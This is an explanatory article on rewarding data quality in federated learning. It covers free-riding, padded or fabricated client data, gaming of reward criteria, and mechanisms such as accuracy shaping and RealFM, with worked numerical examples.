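# Rewarding Data Quality in Federated Learning: Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms and Their Limits

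## How federated learning works and what its clients want

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals, banks or drug companies. Privacy, law, cost and rivalry make such data hard to pool. A phone company cannot easily collect everything its customers type, and twenty hospitals cannot easily combine their patients' records. So a coordinating computer, called the server, sends each client a copy of the model. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which the server combines into a better shared model.

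The term "federated learning" comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had in mind photos and typed text, which are private and quite unlike the public pictures and text a company could use instead. For example, people do not write chat messages in the style of Wikipedia. Medicine has a similar problem for other reasons. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, points out that the total number of patients may be large while their records sit in many health systems that cannot easily merge them.

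Under this arrangement, the server's operator is a buyer who wants to reward clients for good data but never sees the data.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains its copy in the ordinary way: it measures the model's error on a small batch of its records, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats, perhaps going through its whole dataset several times. It sends the server its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. (In the original version the client returns the whole retrained model, which comes to the same arithmetic.) The server averages the updates, counting each one in proportion to the number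 of records behind it, and adds the average to the model. If client k holds n_k records, the clients in the round hold n between them, and Δ_k is client k's update, then

new model = old model + the sum over clients of (n_k / n) × Δ_k.

The method became practical because clients do a lot of training between messages. This let McMahan and colleagues use 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that contacts the server at every training step.

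Suppose three hospitals share a model with a single parameter, the predicted number of days a patient will stay after a certain operation. The current prediction is 4. Hospital A has 100 records with an average stay of 8 days, B has 300 with an average of 4, and C has 600 with an average of 6. Local training moves each hospital's copy of the model halfway towards its local average. A's copy goes from 4 to 6, so A sends an update of +2. B's copy already matches its local average, so B sends 0. C sends +1. Weighted by each hospital's share of the records (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the updates average 0.8, so the new prediction is 4.8. The next round takes it to 5.2, and further rounds bring it towards 5.6, the average over all 1,000 records, even though the hospitals never pool them.

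The weights count every record equally, whichever client holds it, but each client reports its own number of records. If A claims 1,000 records when it has 100, the first round gives about 5.4 instead of 4.8, and the model eventually settles near 6.7, a poor prediction for B and C. The server can't tell from A's update that the claim is false.

### What the server sees, and what it does not

The server receives model updates and claimed dataset sizes from clients. Sometimes it sees only the sum of the updates, because a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation hides the individual ones. It does not receive the records or their labels (the correct answers the model learns from), and it cannot directly observe how much work went into either.

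Hospital B trained honestly and found nothing to change, so its update was 0. A client that did no training and returned the model unchanged would also have sent 0. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes this as the simplest form of free-riding, which means taking the shared model's benefits while contributing little or nothing. In a model with millions of parameters, an update of exactly zero would look suspicious, so more careful free-riders slightly alter the model before returning it.

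Updates can still reveal information about a client's data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model that works from the list of words in a text, where the update can show exactly which words someone has typed. This reduces the client's privacy but helps the server less than one might expect, since a word's presence in a client's data does not establish that a person typed it.

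Comparing clients and distrusting whichever one stands out is unreliable, because honest clients can stand out too. Hospital A's patients may stay 8 days because the hospital takes the oldest and sickest. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every record is a separate draw from the same source, and client datasets are almost never like that. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, sort the ways in which they differ. The inputs can differ, as when people write the same words with different pen strokes. The mix of labels can differ, since photos of kangaroos come mostly from Australia or zoos. The same label can go with different inputs, as when parked cars are covered in snow in some places but not others. The same input can also call for different labels, since people in different regions finish the same sentence differently.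 Some clients also hold vastly more data than others.

The last kind of difference in labels is the hardest to handle when setting rewards. If two clients would give different right answers to the same question, a record can be accurate for one and misleading for the other, and no single model suits both. Avent and colleagues also warn that most experiments imitate non-IID data by splitting a standard dataset by label. They add that how real clients differ was still an open question when they wrote. A check that separates bad clients from unusual ones in such an experiment may not do so in a hospital network.

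### Many devices, or a few institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation, and the difference matters a good deal for rewards. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other gadgets, potentially billions of them. Typically a given phone helps train a given model only once, the server has no name or address for it, and 5% or more of the phones drop out of any round because of battery level, network problems or use by the owner. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, usually between 2 and 100 of them. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) makes the same distinction. An organisation has an identity, can take part in every round, and can sign a contract. The server can keep a history on it, pay it, and exclude it, none of which is easy with an anonymous phone that takes part once.

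The burden of taking part also differs between clients. For a phone owner it is small by design, because the phone trains only when it would otherwise be idle and the owner's typing supplies the labels for a model that predicts the next word. The owner still bears some privacy risk. A hospital or drug company bears a much larger burden. It has to collect and clean the records, often pay specialists to label them, supply the computing, and accept the legal risk that comes with sensitive data.

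In return, an institution may want money, a better model than it could train alone, or an advantage over its rivals. The last can conflict with the other two. For example, a bank gains no advantage from a fraud detector that helps every bank equally. Avent and colleagues describe a firm's worry that its data will improve a model that competitors receive on equal terms despite contributing less. They mention two forms of reward in the literature, cash payments and final models of different quality for different clients, and consider the second especially relevant where clients compete.

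Most working federations are simpler. The largest public example is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. According to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, federated learning is on by default, the owner can turn it off at any time, and it runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. The page doesn't mention payment. It describes the benefit as a better keyboard for everyone, which seems to include people who opt out.

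Gboard does not appear to lack willing clients. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese language model under its older system. Over 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but could not finish it. Google's newer system differs from standard federated learning because phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, to secure server hardware that can run only programs published in advance. It gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. The people who run the training still cannot read the data.

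Lilly TuneLab is an example of federated learning among a few institutions. Eli Lilly offers selected biotech firms the use of models trained on its own laboratory data, which it estimates cost over $1 billion to obtain, and in return the firms contribute training data through federated learning (*Lilly launches TuneLab platform*, 2025). Drug Discovery News reports that access is free and that Lilly makes no claim on the firms' intellectual property, but that the partners' updates also strengthen Lilly's models. The law firm Goodwin says there is no established answer to who owns the improvements that partners' data brings about, so each contract has to settle it (*Proprietary Data and Specialist AI*, 2026). Neither Lilly's announcement nor Goodwin's account mentions cash for the partners, or a better model for those with better data. As far as these accounts go, TuneLab rewards firms with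 models for contributing at all, rather than for the quality of their data.

### The vocabulary of incentives

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya divide clients into obedient ones, who follow the protocol even against their own interests, and rational ones, who follow it when that serves them. They call obedience unrealistic. That seems too harsh for phone owners who never open the settings menu, but rationality is a sensible assumption for firms with budgets and competitors, and it is the one game theory makes.

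A client's utility is the benefit it gets from taking part minus its cost, measured in the same unit. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026), for example, each client chooses how many records to train on. Its benefit grows with the number of records all clients use, while its cost depends on how many it uses itself and rises with that number.

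In a simple example, two hospitals, A and B, each choose whether to label their scans carefully or carelessly. Careful labelling uses resources worth 3, and careless labelling uses none. Each carefully labelled dataset improves the shared model by an amount worth 2 to each hospital. A hospital that stays out gets 0. The table shows A's utility under three reward rules, and B's is the same with the roles swapped.

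| Reward rule | Both careful | Only A careful | Only B careful | Neither careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to each hospital that is careful | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to each, but only if both are careful | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

With no reward, A does better by being careless whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B is careless. Carelessness is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both are careless and get 0, although both would have got 1 by being careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no client can gain by changing only its own choice.

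Under the second rule, care becomes the dominant strategy (3 against 2, and 1 against 0). Under the third rule, A does best to be careful if it expects B to be careful (3 against 2), and careless if it expects B to be careless (0 against −1). There are two Nash equilibria and no dominant strategy, so the rule works only if the hospitals already trust each other. Its advantage is that the server needs to judge only the finished model, not each hospital separately.

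A rule is incentive-compatible when a client best serves its own interests by following the protocol. The second rule is incentive-compatible whatever the other hospital does, but the third is only if the other hospital complies.

Individual rationality is a separate requirement that a client be no worse off for joining than for staying out. The second rule meets it, since a careful hospital gets at least 1, but it costs the server 4 when both hospitals are careful. Budget balance requires that the rewards paid out not exceed the money coming in. A consortium with no outside sponsor could cover the 4 by charging each hospital an entry fee of 2. Care stays dominant because the fee is the same either way, and when both are careful each hospital still ends up with 1. But if B is careless, A ends up with −1 and would have done better to stay out, so joining again depends on trusting the other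 hospital to be careful.

A proof of incentive compatibility covers only the deviations it lists. The second rule covers only careless labelling, and it assumes that the server can detect it. If the server has to rely on the hospital's own report, A can label carelessly, claim to have been careful and still collect the reward, for a utility of 4 instead of the honest 3. A can also label carefully, split the scans between two accounts and collect the reward twice, for a utility of 5. The entry fee removes the gain from splitting, since the extra account pays 2 and earns 2. Similarly, an auction can make it best for a client to state its costs truthfully but leave it free to deliver worthless data at the agreed price.

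In the equilibrium that Maleki and colleagues prove, no client gains by training on more or fewer records. This guarantee does not cover clients that misreport how many records they have. The server weights each client in the average by the number it reports, but their game does not include the option of reporting a false number, as a hospital does when it claims 1,000 records but has 100.

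## What high-quality data means, and why paying for participation or volume misses it

Data quality, as distinct from volume, is how much a given quantity of a client's data improves the model on its intended task. If two hospitals each train on 1,000 records, the one whose records improve the model more has the better data, even if its records look less tidy. Quality depends mostly on whether the labels are correct and whether the records are relevant to the task, add something that other clients' records don't already provide, and are recent enough to reflect the conditions in which people will use the model.

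### The components of quality

Accurate labels probably matter most to data quality. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, trained image classifiers across ten clients. In some runs they gave a share of the pictures random wrong labels, and in others they kept the labels but covered the pictures with visual noise. With clean data, the model classified 69.7% of test photos correctly. When eight of the ten clients had wrong labels on 60% of their pictures, accuracy fell to 31.1%. With the same share of noisy pictures, it was 70.8%, slightly better than with clean data, perhaps because some variety in the pictures helps training. Data that looks poor can therefore still train a good model, though they tested only one level of noise, and enough of it would presumably ruin any picture.

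The pattern of label errors matters too. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, compared random errors with systematic ones, in which every example of one class carries the label of the next class. Systematic errors did the most damage, and the model failed to learn when seven of ten classes were shifted this way.

Relevance depends on the task as well as the records. In an experiment in *Game of Gradients* (2021), ten clients held handwritten digits, and the server did not need the odd-numbered ones. Four of the clients held irrelevant data, and standard federated averaging performed poorly. In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (2020), whoever wants the model supplies a benchmark model, which each client uses to select its relevant records. This suits clients with no stake in how many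 records they train on, but a client paid per record has a reason to label all of them relevant.

Novelty is the component that a client can't check alone, since two hospitals may have treated the same patient and many phones may hold the same forwarded message. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that clients who remove their own duplicates will still miss those they share with others, and that repeated text makes a language model more likely to memorise and reproduce its training data. Repeated text also makes the model worse. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that removing duplicates from seven collections of text, each with 30% of its data duplicated, lowered a small language model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by roughly 4% to 18%.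 The size of the effect is uncertain, because the model did worse on poems with 20% duplicates than with 30%.

Wang and colleagues detect records that several clients hold without revealing the records. A separate key server helps each client turn every record into a coded tag, and identical records produce identical tags. The main server compares the tags and lets only one client train on each record per round, while the others hold their copies in reserve. This works if clients are honest, as Wang and colleagues assume. A client that wanted credit for a copied record could change one character to get a new tag, and the server would miss the copy unless it also looked for near matches. The system also does not determine who should be rewarded when several clients hold the same record.

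Freshness matters when the world changes during training, as it does for traffic or fashion. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning*, give each new record a staleness of 1 and add 1 for every round in which the client keeps it. A client that keeps half of 100 new records and collects 50 more has an average staleness of 1.5 in the next round. In their bound on the model's error, one term shrinks as the total number of records grows, and another grows with average staleness, faster when the task is more time-sensitive. Discarding old records therefore reduces the staleness term but increases the other, and the best balance depends on the task.

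But their payment rule doesn't reflect this balance. The server splits a fixed sum among clients in proportion to how many records each holds, so an old record earns as much as a new one. Freshness comes from a separate instruction to discard a certain share of old data each round, which clients in their model always follow. A real client could ignore the instruction, save the cost of collecting new records, and receive the same payment.

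### Rare cases, near-duplicates and the wrong task

A clinic that treats a rare disease may have correct records of it that almost nobody else has. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call such clients Mavericks in *Is Shapley Value fair?* and point out that a model can't recognise the disease reliably without them. Their data is excellent by the definition above if the model's task includes the rare disease, but nearly worthless to the server if the task covers only common illnesses.

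Even a server that does care may undervalue Mavericks. Huang, Chen and their co-authors argue that common contribution scores, including those based on the Shapley value (a client's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the clients could join), rate Mavericks below other clients early in training and about level with them later, even when Mavericks hold more data. Parts of the derivation rely on steps they call only highly likely, but their simulations gave similar results. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes scoring clients class by class, so that a client can earn credit for a class that only it can supply.

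Suppose a client holds 1,000 scans, ten each of 100 patients. Even if every scan is sharp, correctly labelled, relevant and recent, they are little more useful than one scan per patient for learning how patients differ. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent cases, so scans of 1,000 different patients would give an error about a third as large. Federated averaging still weights the client by all 1,000 records.

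If two clients hold the same useful dataset, either one is valuable alone but adds almost nothing once the other has joined. A client's data quality can therefore drop just because another client joins. A server can't set the right price for a dataset without knowing what the rest of the federation holds.

Finally, a client may have thousands of carefully labelled chest X-rays of adults when the federation wants a model for newborns. Its data is clean but may be useless or even harmful for this model. Recording the client as unreliable would be a mistake, because the next federation might want a model for adults.

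### Unusual data and bad data

Tsai and colleagues tested the effects of excluding clients with unusual data and clients with wrong labels. In one set of experiments, 90 of 100 clients held a balanced mix of image classes and the other ten held only a few classes each. Excluding those ten made the final model less accurate, although it converged in fewer rounds. In another set, 80 of the 100 clients had systematically wrong labels, and excluding them helped a great deal. Because the mislabelled clients were the majority, a server that assumed the majority was right could easily have excluded the correctly labelled clients instead.

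Their quality score doesn't distinguish wrong labels from missing classes. The server's own clean data is used to test each client's model, and the results are scaled from 0 to 1. The score falls both when a client's labels get worse and when it has fewer classes. They acknowledge this. When scores vary widely, their selection rule favours the high scorers, on the grounds that wrong labels teach the model nothing, and they accept that this may exclude useful clients.

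Scott and colleagues found a better signal for wrong labels by running the shared model on each client's own records and measuring how often its predictions disagreed with the client's labels. A mislabelled client had more disagreement than a clean one about 96% of the time on photos and 99% on pictures of house numbers. Measures of the model's uncertainty about a picture, which ignore the label, identified wrongly labelled pictures no better than chance. However, the check runs on the client's side, so a dishonest client could falsely report good results. Rankings of clients also partly reflect honest differences between them. When Scott and colleagues ranked the same clients in runs with no damaged data, some signals still placed one group above the other 67% of the time, where chance is 50%.

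Strict screening can exclude honest clients. Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, tested a reward scheme on 100 clients, ten of which misreported information such as their computing resources. The server gave each client a reliability score, based partly on whether its contribution was an outlier, and dropped those below a threshold. When the clients' data was similar, the server dropped all ten misreporting clients and no others. When the data differed, in a test on income records, a lenient threshold missed 1.4 of the ten on average. Thresholds strict enough to catch all ten also dropped between five and ten honest clients.

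### Paying for taking part

The simplest reward is a fixed fee for each update. Suppose the server pays 5 per round and honest training costs a client 3. An honest client makes 2, while a client that skips the training and sends the model back unchanged makes nearly 5. If the server doubles the fee, the honest client makes 7 and the idle one nearly 10, so the idle client still makes nearly 3 more. A higher fee attracts more clients but doesn't give them a reason to train.

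Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe how an idle client can fake an update by subtracting the last round's shared model from the current one and sending the difference. The result resembles an honest update because it comes from the other clients' recent training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also mentions sending random parameters, which adds noise to the average.

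Even an empty update does harm. In the earlier example of three hospitals predicting length of stay, hospital C held 600 of the 1,000 records. If C returns the model unchanged every round and still claims all 600, the first round moves the prediction from 4 to only 4.2 instead of 4.8. The model eventually settles at 5, the average for A and B alone, instead of 5.6.

### Paying per record

Larger datasets usually train better models, but paying by the record can reward clients for faking data. If the server pays 2 for every record, and a real record costs the client 1 to collect while a fake one costs 0.01 to generate, the client earns 1 on each real record and 1.99 on each fake one.

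| What the client submits | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real records | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 real and 9,000 fake | 20,000 | 1,090 | 18,910 |
| 10,000 fake | 20,000 | 100 | 19,900 |

Padding multiplies the client's profit almost nineteenfold, and submitting only fakes earns slightly more. Fakes are profitable at any price above 0.01, and nobody collects real records at any price below 1, so no single price pays for real data without also paying for fakes.

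Padding also harms the model. If ten clients hold 1,000 records each, each has 10% of the weight in federated averaging. If one of them pads its dataset to 10,000 records, it has 10,000 of 19,000, or about 53% of the weight. If the added records are copies of its real ones, the model tilts towards that client's data. If they are nonsense, more than half the weight goes to an update trained mostly on nonsense.

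The client may not even need to generate fake data, since the server can hardly verify declared volumes, as Wu, Jin and colleagues note in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025). In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), Witt, Toyoda and colleagues cite about a dozen proposals that base rewards on what clients report about themselves, such as data volume, accuracy or costs. They conclude that the dominant strategy under such rules is to report the best possible result without training.

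In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) find that paying by size encourages contributors to submit large invented datasets even when they hand over the data itself. They instead value data by how close it brings the buyer's estimate to the truth, which is the same idea as defining quality by the effect on the model. If a fake record earned nothing, a client would lose 0.01 by making it. Some recent mechanisms still leave quality out. Maleki and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their game doesn't model the quality of individual records.

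It is less clear how many clients would fabricate data. Paid online surveys are a rough comparison, since they also pay strangers per response. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, fewer than 1% of which contained text that a machine had probably written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific, a survey company, paid for the study and built the detector, which could have missed some. Faking responses is certainly getting easier. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that AI agents can complete surveys in seconds and that somebody could run this as a business. Most survey respondents seem to be honest so far, but a few fabricators can do a lot of damage where a client's weight depends on the volume of data it claims to have.

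### Five kinds of client

Clients send bad updates for different reasons, and a reward can influence only some of them.

| Client | What it gains | Can a reward change its choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | It saves the cost of checking and labelling its data | Yes, if better data earns more than the extra care costs |
| Free-rider | It gets the model or the fee without the cost of contributing | Often, if the reward depends on the contribution |
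| Fabricator | It keeps the difference between the price and the cost of a fake | Only if the server can tell fakes from real data often enough |
| Competitor | It gets ahead of its rivals | Sometimes, if the reward is worth more than the advantage |
| Saboteur | It benefits from the damage itself, usually outside the federation | Rarely |

Careless clients are probably the most common, and they mean no harm. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) attributes wrong labels to the high cost of good annotation and weak incentives to pay for it. A reward can address both causes, but some clients don't know that their labels are wrong, and they need feedback more than money.

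The 2025 survey of security and privacy lists lack of data, privacy concerns and weak computers as reasons clients free-ride. A reward can persuade a client that is withholding good data to contribute it, but a client with no data can only leave, which may be the best outcome for everyone else. Equilibrium analysis addresses whether free-riding persists when every client expects the others to free-ride.

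Fabricators respond to money by definition, but incentives can deter them only if their fakes can be detected. Tests that compare clients' submissions with each other can catch some fakes without clean reference data.

A competitor's gain depends on how its rivals do, so a payment that would satisfy another client may not be enough. Some clients distort their updates even without rivalry. Suppose two hospitals have average stays of 8 and 4 days, and the server averages their reports to get 6. Each wants a model that fits its own patients. If the first hospital reports 12, the average becomes 8, which matches its own patients, and the second now has a reason to report 0. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a game of this kind with many clients, each able to scale its update up or down, and finds that on average they exaggerate. A reward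 could offset the gain from exaggerating if the server could estimate that gain.

Saboteurs are the hardest case, because a reward works only on a client that cares about losing it. A client that is paid more to ruin the model than the federation pays it to help will take the larger payment. The server's operator doesn't know how large that payment is, and has to rely on limiting how much harm any one client can do.

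One client can also combine several of these behaviours. *FedMark-FM* (2026), which describes a market for adapting large models, lists clients that split themselves into several identities, copy others' work, overstate their costs, submit poisoned updates, or collude so that their contributions appear to complement each other. Its stated aim is to make common manipulations no more profitable than honesty, on the grounds that a stronger guarantee isn't possible when nobody can verify the raw data.

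### When clients learn the criterion

Rewarding quality requires a measure that the server can calculate, and clients may work out what it is. In *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) design an auction for vehicles that train a shared model. They warn that if the server judges clients by the mix of categories in their data, clients can infer the rule over repeated rounds. Clients may, for example, learn that the server favours large datasets concentrated in a few categories, and change their data to match.

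Tan and colleagues respond by having the server prefer data in the categories that training has covered least so far, so the preferred categories change as training proceeds. A client can't predict which categories will score well because it doesn't know what data the others hold or which clients the server chose last time. This protection depends on clients lacking that information, and they could get some of it by sharing what they know with each other. The score also starts from category counts that each client reports for its own data when it joins.

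Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They propose rating a reward rule by its manipulability, the most a client can raise its score per unit of harm to the model's real performance. Madabushi and colleagues add that rewarding any single factor can encourage misreporting, so their scheme combines several. This makes gaming harder to plan, but each factor still needs a measurement that the client can't fake.

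A participant can reshape its data to fit a criterion without cheating. A hospital that learns that the server rewards rare cases might find more of them, which is the purpose of the reward. It might also relabel ordinary cases as rare, and the category counts it reports would be the same either way.

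## Free-riding, and rewards paid in model accuracy

A server can reward its clients without paying them, because it controls the model they want and can give better versions to those who contribute more. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) worked out how much data this reward could draw from self-interested clients. Much of the later work extends their theoretical model or objects to it.

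The motivating case is a government that orders self-driving car companies to share their driving data. Each data point costs money because someone has to drive to collect it, so a company that can count on everyone else's data may send out fewer cars.

### Why full sharing adds no data

In the model, a client chooses how many data points to collect, m, and pays a cost c for each. A model trained on m points has accuracy a(m), which rises with m, but by less and less for each further point. The client's utility is

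a(m) − cm.

Accuracy and cost are measured in the same unit, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy is worth the same to the client whether the model is poor or nearly perfect.

One accuracy function that fits this description, a simplified version of a standard bound from learning theory, is a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m), or 0 where that is negative. Here a_opt is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and k measures how hard the task is. One more point raises accuracy by about √k / m^(3/2), so a client training alone does best to collect until that gain has fallen to c:

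m* = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3).

With k = 1 and c = 0.000001, m* is 10,000. The client's model is 0.02 below a_opt, the data costs 0.01, and the client's utility is a_opt − 0.03.

In general, utility at m* is a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3). If that is negative, the client does better to collect nothing, so it collects only when c is below a_opt³/(27k). The worked example in the paper instead gives a_opt³/(3k), which is nine times as high and doesn't follow from the utility. It also gives 4a_opt²/k as the number of points needed before the model has any accuracy, where the formula implies 4k/a_opt². Suppose a_opt is 0.95, k is 1,000 and c is 0.0001. By the printed limit of about 0.0003, the client should collect data, but it would spend 0.46 on about 4,600 points and get a model with an accuracy of 0.02. These errors don't affect the theorems, which hold for any accuracy function of this general shape.

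Suppose that ten clients with the same cost train together, and that the server gives all of them the model trained on the pooled data, as standard federated learning does. An extra point benefits everyone, but the client that collects it compares only its own gain with its own cost. That gain depends on the pooled total and falls to c once the total reaches 10,000, so the ten clients together collect no more than one would alone. The theory doesn't determine how they split the collecting. One client might supply all 10,000 points, or each might supply 1,000.

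If costs differ, only the client with the lowest cost per data point collects any data. A client whose points cost eight times as much would collect 2,500 points alone. But the federation already has 10,000, and another point would add 0.000001 to the model's accuracy at a cost of 0.000008, so the client collects none. Karimireddy and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic free-riding. If the task costs too much for any client to do alone, nobody collects anything, even though sharing the cost was a main reason to federate.

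### Accuracy shaping

Their remedy, accuracy shaping, makes the model that a client receives depend on what it contributes.

| Points the client contributes | Accuracy of the model it receives |
|---|---|
| Up to m* | a(m), the same as it would get alone |
| Between m* and m_max | a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*) |
| m_max or more | The accuracy of the full model, trained on everyone's points |

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and m_max is the point where the rising line in the middle row reaches the full model's accuracy.

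Alone, a client would stop at m* points, because each further point would improve its model by less than the point's cost, c. To keep the client collecting, the server uses the other clients' data to raise the gain from each extra point to slightly more than c. At exactly c, the client would be indifferent between continuing and stopping, and at any lower return it would stop at m*. A much higher return would use up the available accuracy too soon. If each extra point returned 2c in the ten-client example, a client would reach the full model at about 17,600 points and collect no more. The server therefore gets the most data by keeping the return barely above c.

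With a return just above c, m_max in the example is the largest m for which

0.000001 × m + 2/√(10m) = 0.03,

or about 26,000 points. The ten clients collect about 260,000 points between them, and the model's accuracy rises from a_opt − 0.02 to about a_opt − 0.004. Each client spends 0.016 more on data than it would alone and gains 0.016 in accuracy, so its utility is still a_opt − 0.03. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule draws more data at equilibrium, as long as the server can carry the rule out and no client does worse than it would alone.

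At this equilibrium every client receives the full model. The threat of a worse one is enough to keep clients contributing, because a client that stopped at 10,000 points would get a model with accuracy 0.02 below a_opt. But clients have to believe the threat. Once the data exists, the server gains nothing by withholding the full model, and Karimireddy and colleagues assume that it follows its published rule. The server also needs a way to produce weaker models, such as adding noise or training on part of the data. Some later schemes use noisy models to punish clients that the server suspects of cheating.

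The table compares the possible outcomes for the ten clients. The last row is the total that would maximize their combined utility.

| Arrangement | Points in the model | Accuracy below a_opt | Cost per client | Utility per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | a_opt − 0.030 |
| Full sharing, work split equally | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.001 | a_opt − 0.021 |
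| Accuracy shaping | 260,000 | 0.004 | 0.026 | a_opt − 0.030 |
| Highest combined utility | 46,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 | a_opt − 0.014 |

Accuracy shaping leaves clients no better off than if they had trained alone, and worse off than under the free-riding it prevents. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the whole gain goes into the model, and so to its eventual users. That may be the right aim for self-driving cars, where a better model saves lives. Clients who could join another federation are harder to persuade, because accuracy shaping guarantees only that they do no worse than they would training alone.

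The rule is more clearly useful when no client could manage the task alone. In the hard task above, with k = 1,000, neither one client nor three would collect any data. Four clients can each collect about 5,000 points and get a model with an accuracy of about 0.5, which just covers their costs. But there is a second equilibrium in which nobody collects anything, because the first client to start has no one else's data to gain. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent this by committing some data of its own.

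### What the rule takes for granted

The model assumes that every client draws its data from the same source. Karimireddy and colleagues defend this assumption with the examples of clients who each label part of a public image collection and cars that take random routes in random conditions. The assumption poorly describes twenty hospitals with different patients.

The server also has to know each client's cost, since c appears in the rule. If a client in the example claimed that its points cost eight times as much as they do, the server would start rewarding it after 2,500 points and give it eight times as much accuracy for each additional point. The client would then reach the full model with about 7,000 points instead of 26,000.

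Karimireddy and colleagues offer a version for clients whose costs are either high or low, where the server knows only the probability of each. The server gives a somewhat weaker model to clients that act as if their costs were high, so that low-cost clients have less reason to imitate them. In this version, some clients do receive worse models at equilibrium, and the server collects less data. Low-cost clients may also keep some extra utility, called information rent, because they could pretend to have high costs. FACT, a later mechanism, uses penalties to encourage truthful reports.

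Every data point counts the same, whatever its quality. Karimireddy and colleagues show that clients with lower costs end up with higher utility, which they welcome because it encourages clients to find cheaper ways of collecting data. But skipping label checks also lowers costs. If carelessness halved a client's cost and the server counted the points as usual, the client's utility would rise from a_opt − 0.030 to about a_opt − 0.024, even if the server noticed the lower cost and adjusted the rule. Karimireddy and colleagues call the assumption that points are interchangeable a significant limitation, and say the results might be quite different without it.

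Finally, the server has to count the points correctly. This is easy in their model, because clients send it the data itself, but not in ordinary federated learning.

Suppose nine clients each contribute 26,000 real points, and the tenth fabricates its 26,000 at a hundredth of the cost. The tenth client passes the threshold and receives the full model. If the fakes do no harm, that model's accuracy is 0.0041 below a_opt instead of 0.0039, a difference the server would struggle to notice. The tenth client's utility rises from a_opt − 0.030 to about a_opt − 0.004. If all ten clients think this way, the rule no longer separates contributors from free-riders, and the number of real points falls back to about 10,000.

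Karimireddy and colleagues concede that if the data had to stay with the clients, the mechanism would need a way to verify it and keep out fake points. Witt and colleagues note that rewards based on clients' own reports may need secure hardware, which many devices are not suited to running. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya point out that training usually converges even with free-riders present, so a finished model is little evidence that clients were honest. One later variant of the sharing rule gives a client more of the others' data if its own passes a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two datasets seem to come from the same source.

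### RealFM: unequal clients and money

Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023) relax several of these premises in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, with a mechanism called RealFM. They argue that going from 98% to 99% accuracy is usually worth more than going from 48% to 49%. So a client's benefit can follow a curve instead of a straight line, for example 1/(1 − a)² − 1, where a is accuracy. On this curve, going from 48% to 49% is worth about 0.15, and going from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500.

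Clients can also have different kinds of data, and each has its own ceiling on the accuracy it can reach. The server keeps a fixed share of the value it gets from the final model and pays out the rest as money, at a flat rate for each data point a client contributes beyond what it would have collected alone. The money covers part of the client's cost, so the extra accuracy only has to cover the rest. When the benefit is linear in accuracy and no money is paid, the rule is the same as that of Karimireddy and colleagues.

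Bornstein and colleagues tested RealFM with 16 simulated clients on two standard image datasets. In some settings, clients contributed more than 10,000 times as much data as they did under a version with a linear benefit. Much of that gap presumably comes from RealFM's benefit curve, since a client that values accuracy so steeply will contribute a lot of data for a small gain. The experiments assume this curve, so they can't show that hospitals or phone owners value accuracy this way.

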